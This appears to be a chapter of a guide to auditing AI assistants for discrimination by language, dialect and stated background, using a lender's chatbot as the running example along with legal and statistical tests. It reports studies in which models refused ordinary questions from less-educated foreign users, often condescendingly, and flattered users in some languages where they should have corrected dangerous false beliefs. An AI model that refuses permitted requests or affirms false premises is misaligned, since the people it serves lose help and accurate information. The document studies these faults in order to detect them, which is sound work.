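Long conversations seem much harder for models than single messages. Anthropic's September card reports that Fable 5.1, without the consumer instructions, responded harmlessly to 99.3 percent of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In simulated conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately from start to finish only 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the consumer instructions, that rose to 94 percent. An auditor who tests only single messages could miss most of the failures.

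The faults aren't always obvious. Anthropic reported in its July card that Claude Opus 5 tended to give long, circuitous replies that might overwhelm someone who was struggling, and that it sometimes speculated about a diagnosis. The company rewrote its consumer instructions to reduce these problems and advised other developers to add similar safeguards. A lender that adds them in English should check that its assistant's Spanish replies get shorter too.

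The single-message results combine all the tested languages, so they don't show whether a Korean speaker gets the same help as an English speaker. The lender's assistant should therefore be tested in each language with crisis messages written by native speakers, because translated English messages would probably leave out phrases like "ya no puedo más", roughly "I can't take any more". A Spanish speaker might write this about a hard week or about ending her life, and the assistant has to tell which from the rest of the conversation. The test set should also include ordinary complaints, because giving every tired borrower a suicide helpline is also a failure.

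The auditor should then call the numbers the assistant gives. In 2024 a chatbot apparently treated Spanish as a sign that an Arizona voter lived abroad, and the same mistake would send a borrower in Phoenix to a helpline in Mexico. A correct American number is little better if nobody who answers it speaks Spanish.

### Differences in tone

The main evidence on tone is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as giving feedback. The sample covered three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. Anthropic then reduced the labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and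 the values users expressed.

Languages differed most on two of the scales. The first ran from warmth to rigour. Claude leaned furthest toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often affirmed people's ideas. It leaned furthest toward rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. On the second scale, Claude was most open about its own errors in Dutch and leaned most toward polished, confident answers in Indonesian.

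Some of this variation may be politeness, since Vij and colleagues also noticed that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where people might find them rude. Anthropic doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable or what causes it. The four scales capture only 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values, and because Claude did the labelling, uneven labelling could explain part of the result.

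Tone matters most when an answer is kind instead of correcting a mistake. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. At the lender, a borrower might write that she plans to skip two payments and assumes this won't affect her hardship plan. If the English answer corrects her and the Hindi one praises her for planning ahead, the Hindi speaker gets less information as well as a different tone.

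*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that ordinary refusal tests check whether a model refuses, so they can miss cases where it quietly agrees with a user's dangerous premise. An auditor can put the same false belief into matched questions in each language and count how often the assistant corrects it. Native speakers can separately grade courtesy, including whether a familiar "you" sounds friendly or contemptuous.

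### Who suffers the legal injury

Discrimination law is easiest to apply when the person writing is the person harmed. If the assistant refuses a harmless question in Spanish, the borrower loses part of a service that English speakers receive. Under the approach in *Spun Steak*, a refusal she can get around by rephrasing is probably an inconvenience, while one that makes her miss the deadline for a hardship plan is a significant harm. If the lender deliberately set a stricter filter for Spanish, she could also ask why, and the answer might support a disparate treatment claim.

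It is harder to base a discrimination claim on harmful answers, because the injured party may not be the user. Suppose the assistant refuses to help forge a pay slip when asked in English but helps when asked in Spanish. The Spanish speaker gets more help than the English speaker, and the lender loses money. If the assistant reveals another customer's balance in Spanish, the injured person is that customer, who may never have written in Spanish. She may have a good privacy claim, but the language gap didn't give her worse service because of her national origin.

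Sometimes the third parties do belong to the protected group. A swindler might use an assistant to write false loan offers in Spanish, and most of the victims would probably be Hispanic. The victims could argue that weak Spanish safeguards had a disparate impact on them. A court would likely object that the swindler chose the victims, and that credit law mainly protects people in their own dealings with a creditor. The argument is stronger if the victims are a lender's customers and the swindler used that lender's assistant.

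An auditor should therefore sort harmful test requests by who would be hurt if the assistant complied. The joint exercise, like many safety tests, mostly used requests that would lead to someone other than the user being injured. Its totals are useful to a government worried about crime but are weak evidence that speakers of a language get worse service. False refusals, missed crises and uncorrected dangerous beliefs are more relevant to a discrimination claim, and published results for current models rarely break these down by language.

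A hospital can rely less on arguments about groups and averages, because it owes each patient meaningful access. If its assistant fails to recognise a Spanish-speaking patient's message about suicide, a crisis test run only in English would be poor evidence that the hospital took reasonable steps.

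## Testing dialects and non-native English

A matched test in English and Spanish does not measure differences in quality between dialects of English. For example, a borrower writing in African American English might ask a lender's assistant, "This payment due Friday?" The lender never decided to offer a service in that dialect, the assistant has no setting for it, and the logs will store her question with all the others in English. If the assistant handles her question worse than "Is this payment due Friday?", the average score for English will not show the difference.

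African American English is also legally different because it is linked to race rather than national origin. Nigerian or Indian English may be linked to both. The link between African American English and race is loose, because many Black Americans don't use the dialect, or don't use it when they write to a bank. The lender could also repeat the argument from *Garcia v. Gloor* that customers can switch to standard English. That argument seems weak here, since a customer who gets a useless answer has no reason to think her grammar caused it.

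### The Rufus audit, step by step

The most practical guide to such a test is *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, by Emma Harvey, Rene Kizilcec and Allison Koenecke. They tried out its five steps on Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.

The first step is to choose the assistant and how to access it. Harvey and her colleagues typed their questions to Rufus in Amazon's mobile app, so they tested the whole product, including its access to the catalogue. They also built a rough copy from another company's model and a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy could answer questions faster, and its answers matched the real Rufus's more than 90 percent of the time in whether they were unsure. But it had no product information, so the researchers couldn't use it to test whether answers were right.

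The researchers then took 30 realistic questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask, such as whether a jacket is machine washable.

In the third step, the researchers rewrote each question using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to produce versions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The rules come from an atlas in which 84 linguists recorded 235 features across 51 dialects. Multi-VALUE always applies features that the dialect requires, but applies moderately common ones 60 percent of the time and rare ones 30 percent of the time. The researchers then made every version less formal in stages, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. With six varieties (counting standard American English) and four levels of formality, the 30 original questions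 became 720.

In the fourth step, they asked Rufus each question from a new account and cleared the chat history every time. They asked each question only once because Rufus kept giving the same answer when they repeated one. An auditor shouldn't assume that other assistants are as consistent.

In the last step, Harvey and colleagues graded the answers. They counted an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and as incorrect if it got the facts wrong or ignored the relevant text on the product page. Compared with standard English, questions in Indian and Singaporean English got significantly more unsure answers, and questions in Indian, Singaporean and African American English got significantly more incorrect ones.

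Much of the trouble came from leaving out "is", which African American and Singaporean English allow and linguists call zero copula. When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108, or 6 percent. When the same question left it out, Rufus failed 25 times out of 36, or 69 percent, by searching for other products. This may be because "this jacket machine washable", without "is" or a question mark, looks a lot like a search query. If so, the cause would be innocent and perhaps easy to fix, but people who write this way would still get worse service.

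Typing errors made matters worse, and more so in the minority dialects. An auditor can measure the added effect by subtracting twice. Suppose typing errors raise the lender's failure rate from 5 to 10 percent in standard English and from 15 to 35 percent in African American English:

added effect = (35 − 15) − (10 − 5) = 15 percentage points

A test with perfect spelling would find a gap of 10 points, while customers typing on their phones would experience one of 25.

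Rufus has probably changed since the audit, so its error rates are a poor guide to how the assistant performs today. An auditor at the lender can still use the audit's method, starting from a list of grammatical features and putting each into a few hardship questions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) suggests negative concord, the use of two negatives for one meaning, as another good feature to test. Negative concord was the strongest trigger for a preference for standard English in six open models. If a borrower writes "I ain't get no letter", the assistant needs to recognise that no letter came.

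### Does generated dialect resemble real writing?

Rewriting by rule changes only the grammar, so a difference in the answers is easy to interpret. But Multi-VALUE picks dialect features at random, which people don't do when they write, and it leaves out most dialect vocabulary. Its developers asked native speakers whether its sentences were grammatical in four of the five dialects that the Rufus audit used, but not in Singaporean English, which produced some of the audit's worst results.

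The atlas also has far more features for some dialects than for others. It lists 76 that are at least rare in Appalachian English but only 32 in Chicano English, and just one of those 32 is pervasive. As a result, many of the "Chicano" questions were identical to the standard ones. Rufus showed no significant gap for Chicano English, but the test could hardly have found one. The result therefore can't reassure a lender that an assistant serves Mexican American customers equally well.

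Asking a language model to write the dialect is quicker but probably worse. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models used the dialect differently from native speakers. Having a model play the customer for a whole conversation doesn't solve this, since *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

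Harvey and her colleagues regard questions from real speakers as the gold standard. They say a test with generated text can show bias against text in African American English, but not directly against Black Americans. A sensible compromise for the lender is to screen a long list of dialect features with generated questions, then pay speakers of the dialect to ask about hardship plans in their own words. The lender could recruit them with a simple question from *Lost in Simulation*, which asked participants whether their everyday English was mostly standard, mostly African American or a mixture, with an option for those who weren't sure.

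The auditor must also measure how often customers write this way, because a large failure on a rare feature may add little to the gap between groups. Suppose the assistant fails 20 points more often when "is" is missing. If Black customers leave it out in 10 percent of their questions and other customers in 2 percent, this feature adds 1.6 points to the racial gap (20 × 0.08). The lender can count the missing verbs in its logs, and customers can report their race in a survey. Guessing their race from their grammar would be unreliable and would build a stereotype into the audit.

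### Non-native English

Unlike a dialect, the English of people who learned it later in life has no fixed set of rules. It varies with their first language and their proficiency. Zhou and colleagues showed that requests for writing help get worse answers when the English is less fluent, and they tried to find out which parts of fluency matter. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at four levels of skill on five scales: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling.

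On the scales the researchers kept in their analysis, each extra point was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better out of five. Going from the bottom to the top of one scale would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary or grammar. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match plain vocabulary or poor structure.

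Including content on that list complicates the result, because a request with poor content is vague or incomplete, and anybody would answer it less well. When the researchers compared requests with closely matched meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The grades also came from a model that agreed only moderately with human graders (a correlation of 0.55). The study is therefore good evidence that a disadvantage exists, but weaker evidence about its cause.

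For the lender's test, the auditor should keep the facts in each question constant and vary only the wording. Someone who writes "I lose job in May, how I can pay less?" should get the same five steps as someone who writes "I lost my job in May. How can I lower my payments?"

### When the dialect changes how the model treats the writer

The way a question is written can affect a model's reply even when the model understands the question. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text in ten varieties of English and had native speakers of each variety rate the replies. For the eight varieties not usually called standard, GPT-3.5's replies were 19 percent worse for stereotyping, 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 15 percent worse for condescension than for the standard varieties. They were also 9 percent worse for comprehension, so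 misunderstanding was part of the problem. When told to imitate the user's style, GPT-4 was warmer and understood more than GPT-3.5, but its replies contained 14 percent more stereotyping.

In the same year, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked what models associate with speakers of African American English. They adapted an old technique called the matched guise, in which listeners judge recordings of one message in two languages or dialects without knowing that the same person made both. The researchers showed models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard English, and asked about the writer of each. The models tended to link the African American English version with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal sentences. When the researchers mentioned race openly, the models were much more complimentary.

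These results became famous, but the paired tweets differed in more than dialect. Harvey and her colleagues point out that the paid workers who wrote the standard versions had instructions to make them formal, with proper punctuation and no emoticons. The workers also often removed swear words, against their instructions. In over 10 percent of the pairs, the African American original contained more swearing than the standard version. A model might judge the writer of a rude tweet harshly in any dialect.

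Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used some of the same tweets to test ten open models on housing. They measured how likely each model was to describe a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate with a given adjective, using the difference between two logarithms:

q = log-probability after the dialect − log-probability after standard English

A q of 0.18 means the adjective is about 20 percent more likely, because e^0.18 ≈ 1.2. For African American English, the average q on negative adjectives was 0.03 for tenants but 0.22 for neighbours. For Nigerian Pidgin, it was 0.18 for tenants and 0.09 for neighbours.

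Both averages are modest. When the researchers replaced the dialects with trivial facts, such as whether someone likes red or blue, the adjectives also shifted, and the dialects moved them only somewhat further. Some shifts didn't fit any stereotype, since Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate. But "foreign" became more than twice as likely for a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin, which is hard to dismiss. Formal Nigerian English did slightly better than standard American English for tenants. Since both varieties are Nigerian, a landlord accused of national-origin discrimination would cite that result to argue that the model was reacting to informal writing.

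*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rating tweets from the same collection for traits such as intelligence and rudeness showed more bias when given both versions of a tweet together. A tool that ranks job applicants or tenants makes this kind of comparison, unlike an assistant that answers one borrower at a time, so its auditor should test it with several candidates at once.

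Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found bias against dialect writers in ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects with standard German translations that a native speaker had corrected, and asked the models to choose between the two writers in each pair. In one task the models assigned the writers jobs, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education. Telling the models that someone writes in dialect produced more bias than showing them text in dialect.

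That seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models responded more favorably when race was explicit. A likely explanation is that developers have tuned their models to be careful about race but not about dialect. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) suggests the same about dialect. The lesson for the lender is to keep remarks such as "customer speaks in dialect" out of the notes that the assistant reads.

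Bavarian speakers would probably have no discrimination claim, because a regional accent doesn't make its speakers an ethnic group under EU law. Speakers of North Frisian, which the study also counts as a dialect, might have a stronger case, since Germany recognises the Frisians as a national minority.

### When the user's background is stated

An auditor can tell the model who is asking instead of changing how the question is written. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused to answer.

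| Person in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.90 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

For a discrimination claim, comparing the two less-educated groups is better than using the usually quoted rise from 3.6 to 10.9 percent, because education isn't a protected characteristic. Between those two groups, the rate rises from 3.0 to 10.9 percent. Among educated people it barely changes, and neither of the other models shows the pattern.

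Accuracy fell more widely, with all three models doing significantly worse on the misconceptions questions for less-educated people and for non-native speakers. In a separate test with closely matched biographies, Claude got 94.8 percent of the science questions right for an educated Iranian and 69.3 percent for a less-educated one. For Americans, accuracy dropped from 94.1 to 91.7 percent. Claude could clearly answer many of the questions it got wrong or refused.

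Poole-Dayan and her colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 percent of Claude's responses to less-educated users. This figure, the study's most quoted, therefore seems to be a share of refusals rather than of all responses, and MIT News' *Study*, the university's own account, describes it that way. Claude refused about 7 percent of questions from the two less-educated groups on average, so about 3 percent of their questions would have received a condescending refusal. Even this estimate is uncertain, because some of the published examples answer the question in mock broken English rather than refusing it.

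The biographies are also flawed. Alexei, the less-educated foreigner, describes his background in broken English ("I speak English but not fancy, yes?"), so the results can't show whether Claude reacted to the background or to the broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the effect.

### Do newer models still do this?

All three models are long out of date. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026, and the closest evidence is mixed.

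*Who's Asking?* (2025) tested later Claude models, from the 3 and 3.5 families. People with a basic reading level got less accurate answers than advanced readers, partly because the models steered them to simpler content. By contrast, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 refused none of 30 career questions asked under eight stated identities, several of them immigrants. Its tone still varied, averaging 0.27 on the study's politeness scale for an older immigrant woman and 0.43 for an older immigrant man.

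*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in two small open models. Saying "I'm Black" made refusals more common, while an instruction in African American English reduced them almost to zero. The dialect instruction also led to more negative content on sensitive subjects such as politics and religion. But the dialect appeared only in a stock opening ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and the text to be completed was in standard English. The study therefore shows that stated identity and dialect can have opposite effects on refusals, but it gives little evidence of whether the models understand the dialect.

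The newest test is in *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026). They took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders and gave them to three recent open models, Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6. They asked each question once with each of 16 biographies and once with none. The safety of the answers differed significantly with the stated race and gender, and most with body size. The study didn't vary English proficiency or national origin, so it doesn't replicate the 11 percent figure, but it does show that some current models still change their advice according to who seems to be asking.

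### Speech recognition

If borrowers telephone the assistant, a speech recogniser has to turn their words into text before the language model sees them. Auditors measure it with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The best-known comparison, led by Koenecke and published in 2020, found that speech recognisers from five large companies had average word error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Those systems are six years old, so the lender needs to test its own recogniser on recordings of the kind of calls it handles.

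The rate also gives every word equal weight. If the recogniser turns "I can't pay in June" into "I can pay in June", it has made one mistake in five words and reversed the meaning. The auditor should therefore count calls in which a mistake changed the outcome, and check names, dates and amounts separately. Local vocabulary can also cause problems. Burke reports that in July 2025 Derby City Council's assistant struggled when a radio presenter called it on air and used Derbyshire words such as "mardy", meaning bad-tempered.

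A complaint filed in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC may show how the law deals with such errors. The American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed it against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which supplied Intuit's video interview system. Their client, a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit, had applied for a promotion and asked for human captioning during the automated interview. According to the complaint, Intuit refused to provide the captioning, turned her down for the promotion, and advised her in feedback to practise active listening. Her lawyers argue that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf people and for speakers of Native American varieties of English. Both companies rejected the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit hadn't used its AI scoring in that interview. The case therefore depends first on what the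 software did, which better logs could settle. It also involves both disability and race, and disability law gives her a separate argument about the captions.

### Matching each test to a legal claim

If the lender's assistant fails because it misreads a dialect, the claim looks like disparate impact, since everyone uses the same system but it handles some people's grammar badly. If the answer gets worse when the borrower mentions that she comes from Iran, and her wording is otherwise the same, the claim looks more like disparate treatment, although she would still have to prove that someone intended to discriminate.

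An auditor can separate the effects of wording and background by varying each independently. The figures here are invented and show the percentage of complete answers.

| | "I grew up in Ohio" | "I grew up in Iran" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 92% | 84% |
| Non-native English | 86% | 78% |

Non-native wording lowers the score by 6 points whichever country the borrower names, and naming Iran lowers it by 8 points whichever wording she uses. The first drop supports a claim of disparate impact, and the second suggests disparate treatment. The Ohio version is important because any personal detail can change an answer. In the study by Wang and colleagues, high-risk answers were about twice as common when no biography was given, so comparing the Iran version with one that has no biography would mix the effect of origin with the effect of giving any personal detail.

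Condescension and stereotypes triggered by dialect are harder to classify. The borrower hasn't stated her race, but the assistant may be responding to it through her grammar. The auditor can ask the assistant to restate her question in standard English before answering. If the restatement is wrong, the assistant misunderstood her. If it's right and she still gets fewer steps or a patronising reply, misunderstanding probably isn't the cause, and her dialect may be serving as a proxy for race.

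The lender should also check whether its own software gives the model the borrower's background. Many companies insert customer details into the model's instructions, and some assistants store facts from earlier conversations. A borrower may never mention where she was born, but the instructions may include that field from her account every time she writes. If the assistant doesn't need the field to explain a hardship plan, the lender can remove it and run the test again.

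## Deciding whether a gap is real and large enough to matter

Once the answers are graded, the auditor has a percentage for each language. She has to decide whether chance could easily explain the gap between them and, separately, whether the gap is big enough for a court or the lender to act on.

A gap is statistically significant when chance is an unlikely explanation for it, and practically significant when it is big enough to matter. Suppose 18 of 20 English answers are complete, but only 14 of 20 Spanish answers are. That gap of 20 percentage points would be serious if it were real, but a few unlucky answers could produce it. Now suppose the lender grades a year of live chats and finds that 90 percent of 40,000 English answers and 89 percent of 8,000 Spanish answers are complete. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times, but the gap is only one percentage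 point.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known US test of whether a gap is large enough to matter is the four-fifths rule from employment law. It compares groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get the job or promotion. Federal agencies generally treat a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If an employer hires 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Hispanic applicants, the ratio is 0.70 and the employer fails the test.

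*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the rule to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The state published the rule in October 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. No scientific reason supports choosing 80 percent rather than 75 or 85.

The four-fifths rule compares percentages without adjusting for sample size. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, simulated hiring and found that the rule often indicated adverse impact when the groups didn't differ at all. The same can happen in a language test. If an assistant gives complete answers 70 percent of the time in both languages and the auditor asks 20 questions in each, one language's measured rate will fall below four-fifths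 of the other's about one time in four.

Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which the agency has since taken down, likewise described the ratio as a rule of thumb when it applied the guidelines to AI hiring tools.

Many efforts to build fair models cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law, as Raghavan and Kim (2026) note in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe how fairness toolkits adopted the ratio as a metric for "disparate impact", a term that already had a different legal meaning. A lender whose dashboard shows a "disparate impact score" of 0.85 hasn't passed a legal test. The rule concerns hiring and promotion, not whether an assistant gives a complete answer about a hardship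 plan.

Even in employment, the rule may not last. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional, partly on the ground that nearly every employment practice has an adverse impact on some group. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November that would rescind the guidelines, effective in January 2027. The statute and other agencies' use of the guidelines would remain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

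The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights incorporated the 1978 guidelines into its rules on employee selection, so the state would probably keep the four-fifths rule for those decisions. The Division's general definition of disparate impact, a "disproportionately negative effect" on a protected class, gives no percentage.

### Two standard deviations

The usual legal test for whether a gap is due to chance comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people, 339 of them Mexican American. Mexican Americans made up about 79 percent of the population, so a random draw should have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12. The shortfall of 349 was therefore about 29 standard deviations.

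The Court remarked in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt a random explanation once the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations". Courts then applied the idea to employment cases. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least two standard deviations about one time in 20. But in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices wrote that the Court had never treated any particular number of standard deviations as decisive.

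Courts disagree about whether a claimant must also show practical significance. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 455 of 508 white officers and 50 of 64 Black officers passed a written promotion exam. The difference was 2.68 standard deviations, but the Second Circuit found the pass rates too close to matter. If two more Black officers had passed, the difference would have fallen below two standard deviations.

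The First Circuit refused to require practical significance in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department used a hair test for drugs, and about 1.3 percent of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3 percent of white ones. Black test-takers passed at 99 percent of the white rate, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. But they failed more than four times as often, and a failed test could end a career. The court let the officers rely on statistical significance, partly because nobody had offered a precise definition of practical significance.

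The lender's assistant could produce similar figures, so an auditor should report the number of extra people harmed as well as the ratios. She can also use the method in *Waisome* to calculate how many answers would have to change before the result stopped being statistically significant.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

The election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues shows how much the result depends on what counts as success. In each language, the six chatbots gave 900 answers to information questions and 300 to loaded ones. The table compares three ways of scoring the same answers.

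| What counts as success | English | Spanish | Success ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | 71% | 55% | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| Not outdated or wrong | 88% | 82% | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| As in the first row, plus false claims rejected in loaded questions | 76% | 63.5% | 0.84 | 1.52 |

The Spanish service fails the four-fifths rule if only complete answers count as successes. It passes if incomplete answers also count, or if the auditor adds the loaded questions, on which the languages were almost equal. The failure ratio is about 1.5 in all three rows, partly by coincidence. For the loaded questions alone, it is 1.2.

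A lender could therefore look at its results and choose the definition that clears it, while a borrower's lawyer could choose the one that doesn't, and both could be sincere. To prevent this, the auditor should write down the main outcome, the question list, the grading rules and the largest acceptable gap before asking any questions. She can still report other outcomes, but she should label them as secondary.

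For a question about a hardship plan, the main outcome should be whether the answer is complete, because a borrower can lose the plan over one missing step. ISD meant its "incomplete" grade for answers that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so it would be hard to justify counting incomplete answers as successes. But de la Fuente and colleagues say that some of these answers only lacked useful details. A list of required elements would separate those answers from the ones that left out something essential. For a question about branch opening hours, an answer that isn't wrong is probably good enough.

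The ratio also varies between products. On complete answers, GPT-5.5 (0.92) and Grok (about 0.85) pass the four-fifths rule, while the other four chatbots fail. A lender should test the product it uses rather than rely on the average of all six.

### Testing one product

GPT-5.5 gave complete answers to 134 of 150 questions in English (89.3 percent) and 123 of 150 in Spanish (82 percent). To check whether luck could explain the gap of 7.3 points, the auditor can divide it by its standard error, which measures how much a gap would typically vary by chance. If *p* is the share of complete answers in both languages together, here 257 out of 300 or 0.857, then:

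standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/150 + 1/150)] = 0.040

z = 0.073 ÷ 0.040 = 1.8

The z value is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. When it is 1.8, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7 percent of the time.

This calculation treats the English and Spanish answers as two unrelated samples, but they answer the same 150 questions. Some questions are hard in any language, and that shared difficulty shouldn't count as random variation in the gap. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, removes it by looking only at questions where the two languages got different results:

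z = (complete only in English − complete only in Spanish) ÷ √(their sum)

If an assistant were equally good in both languages, each of these questions would be as likely to favour Spanish as English. ISD's publication doesn't show how GPT-5.5's results split, so the two splits below are hypothetical, but both fit the published totals.

| | Complete in both | Only in English | Only in Spanish | Complete in neither | z |
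|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 117 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Split B | 109 | 25 | 14 | 2 | 1.8 |

In Split A, the chatbot mostly struggles with the same questions in both languages, which leaves little random variation, and the gap of 11 answers is large by comparison. In Split B, difficulty in one language barely predicts difficulty in the other, and the result is about the same as in the unpaired test. Depending on the actual split, z could be from 1.7 to 3.3. An auditor should therefore publish all four counts, because nobody else can repeat the test from two percentages alone.

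Even Split A is fragile. If two of the 17 questions had also got complete answers in Spanish, z would fall to 1.96, and a court following *Waisome* might dismiss the gap. Nine of ISD's Spanish questions weren't true matches for the English ones, and correcting them could easily remove two of the 17. With so few disagreements, the auditor should also use an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly. For Split A it gives 3.5 percent, while the z value gives 2.2 percent.

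The auditor should ask each question five times, which changes the test slightly. For each question, she works out the share of complete answers in each language and subtracts one share from the other. She then divides the average of these differences by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Treating the five runs as five separate questions would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

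### When several assistants answer the same questions

All six chatbots did worse in Spanish. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, independently of the others, the chance of all six doing worse would have been 1 in 64. But their results weren't independent, because they all answered the same questions. One badly translated question or one recent change in the law could lead several of them to give wrong answers.

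Statisticians call this clustering, and ISD's results show clear signs of it. Across the two languages, about 15 percent of the information answers were outdated or wrong, an average of roughly 2 of the 12 answers to each question. But on four questions, 7 to 9 of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong. One of the four was whether Pennsylvania would tell voters about a mistake on a mail ballot. A 2025 court ruling had established that a missing or wrong date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a ballot, and every chatbot missed this in at least one language.

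A rough formula gives the number of independent answers that a clustered set is worth:

effective number = answers ÷ [1 + (answers per question − 1) × correlation]

The correlation is 0 if one chatbot's result doesn't help predict another's on the same question, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.4, ISD's 900 answers in each language carry as much information as 300 independent answers (900 ÷ 3). If all 900 were independent, the overall gap of 16 points would have a z of about 7. The z falls to about 4 with a correlation of 0.4, and would still be 2.9 with a correlation of 1. So luck in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for the overall gap.

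This formula ignores a second layer of clustering. ISD asked seven of its 15 questions in similar words in all ten states, so a chatbot that handles "¿Puedo votar por correo?" badly in Utah may well do so in Ohio too. This further reduces the independent evidence, though probably not by enough to cast doubt on the overall gap.

An auditor can use the bootstrap to account for clustering without estimating a correlation. A computer draws 150 questions at random from the list, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question together. It calculates the gap, then repeats the draw and calculation several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of those gaps gives a reasonable range for the true gap. If groups of questions are nearly identical, the computer should draw whole groups instead of single questions.

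### Testing many languages

Suppose the lender tests 20 languages and treats a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. If the assistant were equally good in all 20 and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, which could lead the lender to spend months trying to fix a nonexistent problem in, say, Polish.

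The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also hides many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less severe, because it limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the languages flagged. The auditor ranks the results from the smallest probability to the largest and compares each one with its own limit:

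limit = rank ÷ number of tests × 5 percent

She finds the last result within its limit and flags it along with everything above it. The figures here are invented.

| Language | Probability under chance | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 0.1% | 1% | Yes |
| Vietnamese | 1.2% | 2% | Yes |
| Spanish | 2.1% | 3% | Yes |
| Tagalog | 4.5% | 4% | No |
| Korean | 30% | 5% | No |

The Bonferroni correction would have set a limit of 1 percent for all five languages and flagged only Haitian Creole. Uppadhyay and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method when comparing five resource tiers of languages. All ten pairs of tiers still differed significantly after the correction when the researchers pooled results from seven models.

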